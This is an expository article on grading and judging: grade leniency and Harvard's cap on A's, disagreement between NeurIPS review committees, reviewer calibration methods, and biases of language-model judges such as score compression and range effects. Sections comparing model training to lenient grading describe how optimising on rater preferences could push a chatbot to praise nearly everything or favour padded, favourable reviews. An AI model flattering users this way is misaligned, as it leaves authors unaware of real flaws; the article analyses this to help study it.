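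Leniency may even affect pupils' earnings. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) studied high schools in Los Angeles and Maryland. They measured a teacher's leniency by how far grades exceeded those predicted from pupils' test scores, earlier grades and other records. They estimated each teacher's leniency from other years' classes to avoid circular results. Having mathematics and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient lowered pupils' test scores the next year by about 0.02 standard deviations. It also reduced their chance of graduating from high school by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland.

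Denning and colleagues estimate that one such teacher reduces pupils' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching. Spread over 100 pupils, that would be about $2,100 each. The schools did not assign pupils to teachers at random, although the measure passed checks for bias from earlier differences between pupils. Lenient teachers also tended to raise test scores less during the year they taught, so the effect of their grades is hard to separate completely from that of weaker teaching.

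The harm likely occurs because pupils work less when a good grade is easy to get. When Wellesley later hid first-semester letter grades, instructors still recorded them, and *Making the (Letter) Grade* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2024) found that the recorded grades fell by 0.13 points, which fits this explanation.

Leniency at the pass mark had different effects. In Denning and colleagues' data, teachers who were more willing to pass weak pupils had no effect on later test scores but raised high school graduation by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. Fewer of their pupils had to repeat a year, but fewer also went on to bachelor's degrees. A pupil who would otherwise fail may benefit from a generous mark that would only make a stronger pupil complacent.

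### Harvard's cap and percentile ranks

Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 in May 2026 to limit A's, according to Harvard's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. From autumn 2027, teachers may give A's to at most 20% of the undergraduates in a course, plus four more students. The largest permitted share in a class of n undergraduates is therefore 20% + 4/n.

| Class size | Most A's allowed | Share of the class |
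|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 40% |
| 100 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 24% |

The cap allows a class of 10 two and a half times the share of A's that it allows a class of 100. Harvard expects about 34% of grades to be A's overall, roughly the level of 2010. Teachers can still give everyone else an A−, so grades below an A could remain as compressed as before. Courses can avoid the cap only by replacing letter grades with "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory".

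In a separate vote, of 498 to 157, the faculty decided to award honours and prizes by average percentile rank instead of average grade. Harvard's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) defines a student's percentile rank in a course as

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

where r is the student's position counting up from the lowest grade, and students with the same grade share the average of their positions. Suppose a course of 100 gives 20 A's and 80 A−'s. The students with an A− share positions 1 to 80, so r is 40.5 and their percentile rank is 40%. If the teacher gives 70 A's instead, an A− is worth only 15%.

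Percentile ranks take away the reward for lenient grading. The average rank in a class is always 50%, so a teacher can't raise every student's rank. A teacher who gives the whole class A's puts every student at 50%, which helps weak students and hurts strong ones. Teachers can also submit the raw scores behind their grades, which separates students with the same letter grade. The ranks won't appear on transcripts, so employers will still see only the grades.

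The cap has no results yet, and Harvard plans to review it after three years. Persuasion had already had some effect. After Claybaugh's report urged teachers to grade more strictly, the share of A's fell from 60% to 53% in one semester, according to Cipriano. Yale had earlier circulated data on grades in the hope of changing them, but its grades stayed high.

### The case against fixed shares

Capping A's at a fixed share misgrades any unusually strong class. Suppose that 20% of all students deserve an A and that chance alone decides which class they are in. With a plain 20% cap, a class of 10 would have too few A's for its deserving students 32% of the time. Allowing four extra A's would reduce that to less than 0.1%. For a class of 100, the four extra A's would reduce the chance from 44% to 13%.

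But students don't end up in a course purely by chance. If half of the 100 students in an advanced course deserve an A, Harvard's cap denies it to 26 of them. The cap does less harm in a weak class, because teachers can give fewer As than it allows.

Percentile ranks can overstate or understate a student's quality. If quality within each class follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a student of quality 7 would be at about the 84th percentile in a class that averages 6 and at about the 16th in a class that averages 8. In the linear model of a judge, a class's average mark depends on both the teacher's severity and the students' average quality, and ranking within the class removes both. Ranks are fairer than raw marks if teachers differ more in severity than classes differ in average quality. The argument for ranks is therefore strong for large classes with a typical mix of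 students, because their average quality is similar, but weak for a small seminar that attracts the best students.

Opponents at Harvard also feared that the cap would worsen relations between students. Richard Thomas, a professor of classics quoted in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, said that classes of 20 or fewer should involve collaborative learning, and that imposing an outcome would probably breed "cut-throat competition". In a student survey, 85% of respondents rejected the cap. Supporters reply that students already compete through clubs and extra qualifications because their grades no longer set them apart. Harvard also argues that everyone in a class can master the material and get an A−, but that distinction is by definition limited to a few.

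### How far the comparison with model training goes

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings is like evaluating teachers by their students' ratings, because in both cases the people whose work is judged also reward the judge. At Wellesley, the reward for leniency was small. A teacher may respond weakly to a small reward or strongly to an imagined one, but optimisation can make a chatbot praise almost everything even if raters only slightly prefer praise. None of these studies involved language models, so they can't show how large the effect would be in training.

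The teachers and employers also knew more than their marks conveyed, and they shared some of it when the rules changed or someone asked them in private. Similar approaches may work for some models, such as the two from OpenAI whose percentile estimates in Guo's tests showed distinctions that their ratings didn't. But they won't help a model that hasn't noticed a paper's flaws.

Another difference is that an inflated grade misleads employers and admissions committees, while the only reader of a chatbot's critique is often the author who asked for it. That author enjoys the praise but is also the one harmed by not learning what is wrong with the story. The high school data suggest that lenient marking can harm pupils even when they are happy with their marks, though a year with a teacher is very different from a few minutes with a chatbot.

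Fixed shares are also hard to apply when a judge sees one work at a time. Filippas and colleagues raise this problem for online markets, where employers rate freelancers one by one. A chatbot commenting on a single story has the same problem unless developers give it other stories for comparison.

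## How consistent human peer reviewers are

Developers train model reviewers on human reviews, and researchers test these models against human scores and decisions. If two groups of people often disagree about the same paper, some of a model's apparent mistakes are noise in the human verdicts. The best evidence on how often such groups disagree comes from NeurIPS, which has twice had two separate committees review a random tenth of its submissions.

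### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two committees, and reviewers did not know which papers the other committee was reading. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. The committees reached different decisions on 25.9% of the papers.

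The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report these results:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee did not | 96 | 580 | 676 |
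| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also conclude that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference reran its reviews. This second figure is larger because it excludes the papers that neither committee accepted, which were most of the 882. The committees made 206 + 195 = 401 acceptances, and in 203 of these (50.6%) the other committee did not accept the paper. In general, if the committees disagree on a share d of papers and each accepts a share a, the share of acceptances that a rerun would reverse is d/(2a).

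Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery would disagree on 35% of all papers, and a rerun would reverse 77% of acceptances. The real committees agreed more than that on which papers to accept, but not on which to highlight. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or spotlights (short highlighted presentations), with only three in common. They disagreed about these selections on only 5% of all papers, but a rerun would change 89% of the selections. A model that fails to tell papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters is failing at a task on which human committees barely agree.

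The share of matching decisions is a poor way to compare a model with people, because a judge that rejected every paper would have agreed with each committee about 77% of the time, as often as the committees agreed with each other. The AUROC of one committee's average scores against the other committee's decisions would be more informative. The two sets of average scores had a correlation of 0.586, which implies an AUROC of about 0.79 if scores are normally distributed and each committee accepts its top 22.7%. The human averages in two of the ICLR comparisons reached 0.86 and 0.92, but those scores had influenced the decisions. The models' AUROCs, mostly around 0.7 and up to 0.79 for GPT-5.4, are therefore closer to human performance than they first appear, although the conferences and mixes of papers differ.

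Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and allowing for these marks lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In their responses, area chairs called the paper borderline 48% of the time, stood by the original decision 45% of the time, and thought the other committee was right only 7% of the time. For 24 papers, however, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

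Two features of the experiment bias the 23% disagreement rate in opposite directions. Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, which would increase disagreement. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and excluding these raises the rate to 26.6%.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used the ordinary reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often a second committee would have reached a different decision. The estimate was 20% to 25%, with no reliable trend over time. This is probably too low, because the same method, with four reviewers per paper, gave 21.9% when Huang compared it with the 26.6% from NeurIPS. The main estimate leaves out random variation in area chairs' decisions, which could explain the gap.

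Reviewers are inconsistent outside machine learning too. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had recently accepted them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals reviewed nine of the papers again and rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in method. In clinical neuroscience, a study from 2000 found that reviewers agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

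### Review scores and later citations

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct. This is a particular risk when models do the reviewing. *APRES* (2026) found that model reviewers can be significantly more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, but models that all score confident wording highly would also agree on the wrong papers.

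Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence checked the 2014 reviewers' judgment against the number of citations the papers had received. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for these the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

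The contrast is weaker than it looks. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and correlations shrink when scores cover a narrow range. If scores follow a normal curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.15, even if reviewers judged good and bad papers equally well. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, and acceptance at a famous conference may itself attract them.

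Among accepted papers, citations correlated more strongly with reviewers' ratings of their own confidence (0.25) than with the scores they gave. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers may also be more likely to cite.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers disagree partly because some are stricter than others and some use a narrower range of scores, so one person's 6 may be another's 8. This miscalibration is unfair to authors whose papers happen to go to strict reviewers.

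Cortes and Lawrence measured differences in severity by treating each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + offset of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper

The offset is the reviewer's severity, and the model doesn't include differences in compression. When it was fitted to about 6,000 scores, its three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 (the offset) and 1.27. Differences in severity accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores. Half of the remaining variation was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

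Even this estimate probably overstates how consistent the reviewers are. If half the variation were shared, the average scores of two three-person committees should have a correlation of 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that only about 30% of the variation in a single review is shared. Reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and often move towards each other's scores, so some of the agreement that the model attributes to the paper's quality may come from the discussion. Huang describes the same problem in the ICLR data.

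### How normalisation can backfire

The simplest correction is to subtract each reviewer's average score and divide by the spread (standard deviation) of that reviewer's scores. Everyone's scores then have the same average and the same spread. Suppose Ana and Ben each review three papers and both score them perfectly, but Ana happens to draw three strong ones:

| Reviewer | Scores (equal to true quality) | Average | Spread | Normalised scores |
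|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Ben | 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 3 | −1, 0, 1 |

Subtracting the averages ranks Ana's paper of quality 7 below Ben's paper of quality 5. Dividing by the spread then makes the small differences between Ana's papers look as large as those between Ben's, so Ben's paper of quality 8 ties with Ana's 9 and ranks above her 8.

If Ana's papers had been worth 4, 5 and 6 and she had been three points too lenient, subtracting her average would have been correct. Her scores would still be 7, 8 and 9, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from her scores alone.

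The variances from 2014 show which situation is more typical. A single uncorrected score has a correlation of √(1.28/2.79) = 0.68 with the quality of the paper. After subtracting the average of the reviewer's n scores, the correlation is

√(1 − 1/n) × √(1.28/2.55)

With three papers per reviewer, this is 0.58, so the correction makes the scores worse. The correction starts to help only at 12 papers per reviewer. In 2014, most reviewers had four papers and none had more than five.

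Experience at another conference supports this. John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful", as quoted in *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022).

A partial correction is safer. With the 2014 variances and three papers per reviewer, the best estimate of a reviewer's offset is only about a fifth of the gap between that reviewer's average and the overall average. The rest is more likely to come from the papers the reviewer was assigned and the reviewer's opinions of them. Cortes and Lawrence's method makes partial corrections and also uses other reviewers' opinions of the same papers.

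Another option is to discard the scores and keep only each reviewer's ranking, as Harvard's percentile ranks do with grades. But Ana and Ben would each submit a first, a second and a third, and their rankings wouldn't show that Ana's third is better than Ben's second.

### Fitting a line for each reviewer

When reviewers score some of the same papers, those scores can show whether a reviewer is lenient or just received better papers. Suppose Ana gives two papers 5 and 9, and Ben gives them 4 and 6. Ben's scores equal half of Ana's plus 1.5, so if he gives a third paper a 5, Ana would have given it a 7. Two shared papers are enough because a straight line has two unknowns, its slope and its intercept.

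Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, extend this to a whole conference. They assume that each reviewer perceives a paper's quality with some error, then converts that perceived quality into a score using their own linear function. The method searches for the paper qualities and linear functions that reproduce all the scores with the smallest sum of squared errors.

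Suppose reviewers make no errors. Each reviewer starts as a separate group, and any two groups with at least two papers in common are merged. If this eventually produces one group that covers every paper, the method provably recovers every paper's quality, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. Otherwise, recovery isn't guaranteed. A conference could therefore link the groups by asking a few reviewers to read two extra papers each.

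Tan and colleagues simulated a conference with 1,000 papers and five papers per reviewer, then tried to find the best tenth of the papers. Ranking by average score found 39% of them, while least-squares calibration found 80%. But the simulation favored calibration because the variance of the reviewers' errors was only about a sixth of the variance in quality, whereas in the 2014 NeurIPS data, opinion varied as much as quality did.

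The gain was much smaller on real marks that University of Hamburg students had given each other's homework. With the teaching assistants' marks as the standard, simple averages identified 80.9% of the top half, and the least-squares method identified 82.2%. Two earlier calibration methods did slightly worse than simple averages. A version of Tan and colleagues' method that assumed only that a reviewer's scores rise with perceived quality also did worse, identifying 78.5%.

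Authors can supply information too. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites research on ICML 2023 by Su and colleagues, who adjusted review scores using authors' rankings of their own submissions. The adjusted scores were better than the raw scores at estimating the average score reviewers would give a paper. Authors' rankings are noisy too. In a 2021 NeurIPS survey, co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

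Calibration can also expose reviewers' identities. If a conference publishes its scores and then accepts the lower-scoring of two papers, an observer may guess that the accepted paper had a reviewer known to be strict. Ding and colleagues worked out the best trade-off between protecting reviewers and accepting the better paper, for two papers and two reviewers. The conference sometimes decides as if the reviewers had swapped papers, which protects them but means it accepts the weaker paper more often.

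A model judge that scores every submission avoids much of this trouble, because its severity is the same for all of them. Developers can set its overall level using anchor essays with known scores.

### Asking reviewers to predict each other's verdicts

None of these corrections to reviewers' scores removes a bias that all of a paper's reviewers share. If a long proof impresses everyone, the paper's average score is too high even if no reviewer is unusually lenient. In *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, Lu and Kong (2023) propose asking each reviewer for a verdict and for the probability that another reviewer would accept the paper. A reviewer who knows that long proofs impress other reviewers will give a higher probability, and the conference can then compare the actual votes with the expected ones.

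Let v be the share of reviewers who vote to accept. Let p₁ be the average prediction among those who voted to accept and p₀ the average among those who voted to reject. If reviewers revise their expectations correctly in the light of their own opinion, the share of acceptances they expected beforehand is

m = p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁)

and the corrected score is

(v − m) / √(m(1 − m)(p₁ − p₀))

Here are two papers with the same votes:

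| Paper | Votes to accept | p₁ | p₀ | Expected share m | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long proof | 2 of 3 | 90% | 70% | 87.5% | −1.4 |
| Short proof | 2 of 3 | 50% | 30% | 37.5% | 1.3 |

The paper with the short proof ranks higher because it did better than its reviewers expected.

The denominator corrects for carelessness. If half of a paper's reviewers vote without reading it properly, the gap between actual and expected votes halves on average. But a reviewer's own vote now predicts others' votes less well, so the two camps' predictions move closer together and the denominator also halves. The corrected score stays the same on average, though it becomes noisier.

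Lu and Kong tested the method only in simulations with three or five reviewers per paper, where it was at least as accurate as counting votes. Real reviewers may not revise their expectations as neatly as simulated ones, and they can't predict the effect of a bias they are unaware of. The method also assumes that the same bias affects everyone who reviews a given paper, so Lu and Kong suggest first correcting for differences in severity between reviewers. A unanimous vote gets a score of plus or minus infinity, so the method can't rank the papers that all their reviewers liked.

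### Ratings of reviews

Developers who want to reward good reviews, not just scores that match human ones, could ask people to rate the reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliable such ratings are at NeurIPS 2022, where 7,740 volunteers rated 9,870 reviews on a scale from 1 to 7.

For a randomised trial, the researchers took ten reviews and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the multiple-choice answers as sentences, but added no new content. They then gave each of 458 evaluators, who had not seen the original reviews, a paper and either the short or the long version of one of its reviews. Evaluators rated the padded reviews 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. They even rated the padded reviews 0.83 points higher, on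 a five-point scale, for covering the required points.

Authors were biased towards reviews that recommended acceptance. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other evaluators had rated them about equally good. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average. Reviewers, area chairs and outside evaluators showed no strong preference of this kind.

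Evaluators also disagreed with each other. Leaving out ties, two people who rated the same two reviews put them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time. Random ordering would give 50%, and reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed 25% to 30% of the time on the same measure. Goldberg and colleagues fitted the equation that Cortes and Lawrence had used for papers, and their estimates imply that about a third of the variation in ratings reflected the quality of the review. The rest came from the evaluator's severity and personal opinion.

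Random disagreement averages out over enough ratings, but optimisation amplifies a bias that evaluators share, such as a preference for praise. In the trial, evaluators rated a padded review above the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If a reward model learned this preference, optimisation at the strength first used in the poem example (β = 2) would raise the share of padded reviews from 50% to 76%. Authors preferred favourable reviews 82% of the time, and the same optimisation would raise the share of favourable reviews from 50% to 95%. These figures are rough because the evaluators rated reviews on a scale rather than choosing between them, but they suggest that authors are the worst people to rate reviews of their own work.

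The trial used only ten reviews, and its evaluators knew they were taking part in research and that nothing depended on their ratings. Human approval still carries some information about a review's quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which reviewers assessed an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that identified more of them. Developers could directly reward models for finding such flaws, which would remove the advantage of padding, but they would also need to penalise false criticisms.

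## Rubrics, scales and comparisons that spread scores apart

Human reviewers' scores are hard to correct, partly because each reviewer reads only a few papers. A model judge can score thousands of works several times each, in any scoring format, so researchers can measure how much of the bunching in its scores comes from the format.

Usually, the judge reads one text and returns one whole number. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested this format with 12 open-weight models. They used 5,000 chatbot requests with two answers each, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The models scored every answer separately, ten times on a scale from 1 to 5 and ten times from 1 to 10.

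The scores were high and unstable. Two of the models gave even the rejected answers an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. The steadiest models repeated their most common score for an answer 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady ones 40% to 50%. Ties were very common:

| Model | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower | Correct, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
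| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61% | 27% | 12% | 75% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 17% | 69% | 14% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 51% |
| Average of all 12 | 1–5 | 34% | 53% | 13% | 60% |
| Average of all 12 | 1–10 | 43% | 36% | 21% | 61% |

Doubling the number of available scores cut ties by a third, but the models discriminated hardly any better. About half of the broken ties became correct orderings, and the rest became wrong ones. InternLM2.5 was guessing on both scales, though with fewer ties on the longer scale, its guesses looked more like real distinctions.

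### How the range changes the scores

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions and then score its own answers on thirteen ranges, keeping everything else the same. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 79% of the answers a 5. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58% of the answers a 7.0, its most common score, which is only 80% of the way up the range. The model seems to favour certain numbers near the top of a range, whether or not they are the maximum.

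Results differed between ordinary scales too, not just on unusual ones such as 6.2 to 7.2. On a set of difficult everyday requests, the average was 97% on the scale from 0 to 5 and 93% on the scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Changing the range moved scores more often for tasks such as writing than for questions with checkable answers.

Telling the model to give an excellent answer the maximum score brought scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale closer to those on the 0–5 scale. The share of mathematics scores that differed by more than 10 percentage points fell from 65% to 3%. For the everyday requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%, perhaps because it is less clear what counts as excellent there.

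A change of range can also alter which works a judge puts first. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate the coherence of news summaries on four five-point scales that differed only in their starting number. The rank correlations with human ratings were:

| Model | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
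| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Llama gave mostly 4s on a scale from 2 to 6. Smaller models from the same family tend to favour the same numbers, so Fujinuma subtracted part of a smaller model's log-probabilities from the larger model's before choosing a score. This raised Qwen's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.44.

These are small models, and stronger models' scores usually change less when the scale changes. When Kim and colleagues replaced the scale from 0 to 5 with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 99% of Llama 3.1 8B's scores moved by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 13% of GPT-5.4's. No range is best for every model and dataset. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on 30 combinations of model and dataset, and each range was best at least once.

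### The audit of twelve essay graders

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit measured severity and compression in essay grading. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The audit covered 2,377 essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. The twelve judges, from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, scored each essay at least three times, but one became unavailable before it could score the English essays.

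On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge, scored 30 points above the human average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe, scored 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe models differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider spread than two, but after allowing for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the raters.

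The Portuguese scores also looked heavily compressed. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points higher than people had, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this gap comes from luck in the human marks, which also exaggerates models' leniency towards weak conference papers. The English essays had two independent human scores, so Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping them by one rater's score and comparing the models with the other rater. This fairer test showed compression on only two of the four sets and the reverse on one. The Portuguese figures are therefore upper limits on the compression, and a school can't assume that a model will score its weak writers too high.

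Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. Correcting for severity did not detectably change which judges agreed best with people. Sunkavalli had also expected new model versions to change severity without changing agreement with human scores, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. The whole audit cost about $460 in model use, so a school system could afford to run one on its own essays.

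### Anchor essays and the limits of rescaling

Calibrating a model judge takes anchor essays, which people have already scored. Sunkavalli tested three kinds of adjustment on Portuguese essays that were not among the anchors:

| Adjustment | Anchor essays | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
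| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors gave almost all the benefit of 100. Fitting a straight line also corrects for compression, but its lead over simple subtraction was within the margin of error. Percentile matching, which gives an essay at the judge's 90th percentile the human score at that percentile, did worse than subtraction because it also reproduces the quirks of the 100 anchors.

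Anchors can also show whether a model update has shifted scores. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores for the same Portuguese essays by an average of 133 points, which a school could mistake for a decline in its pupils' writing. Scoring 20 anchors with both versions would detect each of four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 anchors.

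None of these adjustments brought the error close to zero, because rescaling changes severity and spread but adds no information about order. In the linear model of a judge, rescaling multiplies b and σ by the same factor, so b/σ stays the same. Any other conversion that keeps scores in the same order has the same limit. If the judge ranked the weaker essay first, it stays first, and tied essays stay tied.

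Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, show how easy it is to mistake better placement of scores on a scale for better judgment. They gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 papers, chosen to cover the full range of human scores. In one test, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared papers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into ratings on the same scale.

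The direct ratings were compressed, with 97% between 6 and 8 and 87 papers sharing the top score. With a pass mark of 6, direct rating rejected only 4% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, while the comparisons rejected 66%. Yet the two methods ranked the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the human scores were 0.42 for direct rating and 0.41 for comparison.

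Huang and Zhou then used all 11,513 scored submissions and set a separate pass mark for each method so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Direct rating rose from 0.004 to 0.112, overtaking comparison at 0.079. Both figures are poor, and rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either method.

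To rank works more accurately, a judge needs more information about them or has to make better use of what it has. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) got new information about proposed solutions to research-level mathematics problems by checking whether each solution helped a model solve related problems with known answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, this method separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 when the same model judged the solutions directly. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a short story is good.

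### Showing scored examples to the judge

Developers can also put the anchors in the prompt to show the judge what a given score means. This could improve the order as well as the placement, but the results have been disappointing. Huang and Zhou showed GPT-4o mini the three most similar papers from an earlier conference, along with their scores. The rank correlation was 0.37, no better than without the examples, and the average score was even more inflated. They blame the choice of anchors, whose scores covered only a small part of the scale.

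Giving a model examples of every score may not be enough either. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score clock drawings, which are used to test for cognitive impairment, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models avoided both ends of the scale, often giving a 1 instead of a 0 and a 4 instead of a 5. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each score, did not remove the problem. In the conference test by Zhu and colleagues, reference papers for every score only partly corrected GPT-5-mini's overly high scores.

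### Averaging over score probabilities

Just before a model writes a score, it has a probability for each number it could write. The usual format keeps one number and throws the rest away. Suppose a judge has these probabilities for two texts:

| Text | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most probable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 7 | 6.6 |
| B | 0% | 10% | 55% | 30% | 5% | 7 | 7.3 |

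A judge that always writes the most probable number gives both texts a 7. If it picks a number at random according to these probabilities, B comes out ahead 55% of the time and the texts tie about a third of the time. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results gives 6.6 for A and 7.3 for B:

A: 5 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1 = 6.6

B: 6 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.55 + 8 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.05 = 7.3

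Rescaling couldn't have separated the two 7s. The average can, because it uses information that the judge already had.

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, the average picked the preferred answer up to 5 percentage points more often than ordinary scores from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average was more accurate than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases. In the same study, averages usually worked better when the model did not reason in writing first. After writing an argument for a 7, a model may give 7 nearly all the probability, so the average would barely differ from the most probable score.

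The method works only if the model's probabilities are accessible and informative. It failed completely with Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, which did not follow the new prompts. Qwen3 14B's probabilities were also unreliable, but Girrbach and colleagues got better results by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity.

Developers who can't see the probabilities can average several ratings instead. In Huang and Zhou's test, averaging five direct ratings of each paper raised GPT-4o mini's rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, which was higher than pairwise comparison achieved with the same number of requests.

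### Scoring one criterion at a time

In Sunkavalli's audit, requesting a score for each criterion separately, rather than all at once, halved the median halo. That test used six of the cheaper models and 125 Portuguese essays, and halo fell in five of the six models. With separate requests, a pupil with good grammar and a weak argument is more likely to get different marks for the two, though the overall ranking may not improve.

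Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both formats with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts with human judgments, including essays by language learners. With separate requests, the models matched the human score exactly on only 14% to 30% of criteria for the learners' essays, while a human rater matched the other raters 51% of the time. On six of the seven sets with graded criteria, all three models scored more harshly than people on average.

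In both formats, the judges agreed with each other on the graded criteria more than they agreed with people. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for fixed answers. When Jev was confident and wrong, the other models made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging across several models can't remove mistakes they all make.

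### Turning comparisons into a ranking

A judge that compares two texts doesn't need to decide what a score of 7 means. *LCES* (2025), a method for grading essays, asks a model which of two essays is better, then asks again with their order swapped, because models tend to favour the essay in one position. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. LCES uses these results to train a small program that scores each essay.

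The simplest way to get a ranking is to compare every pair and count wins. With 100 essays, this takes 9,900 requests if each pair appears in both orders. The Bradley–Terry model can rank the essays with fewer. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) explains that the model gives each work a strength and chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable, using the same formula that reward models apply to preference pairs.

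If A beats B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C three times in four, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a 90% chance that A wins, even if nobody has compared A and C.

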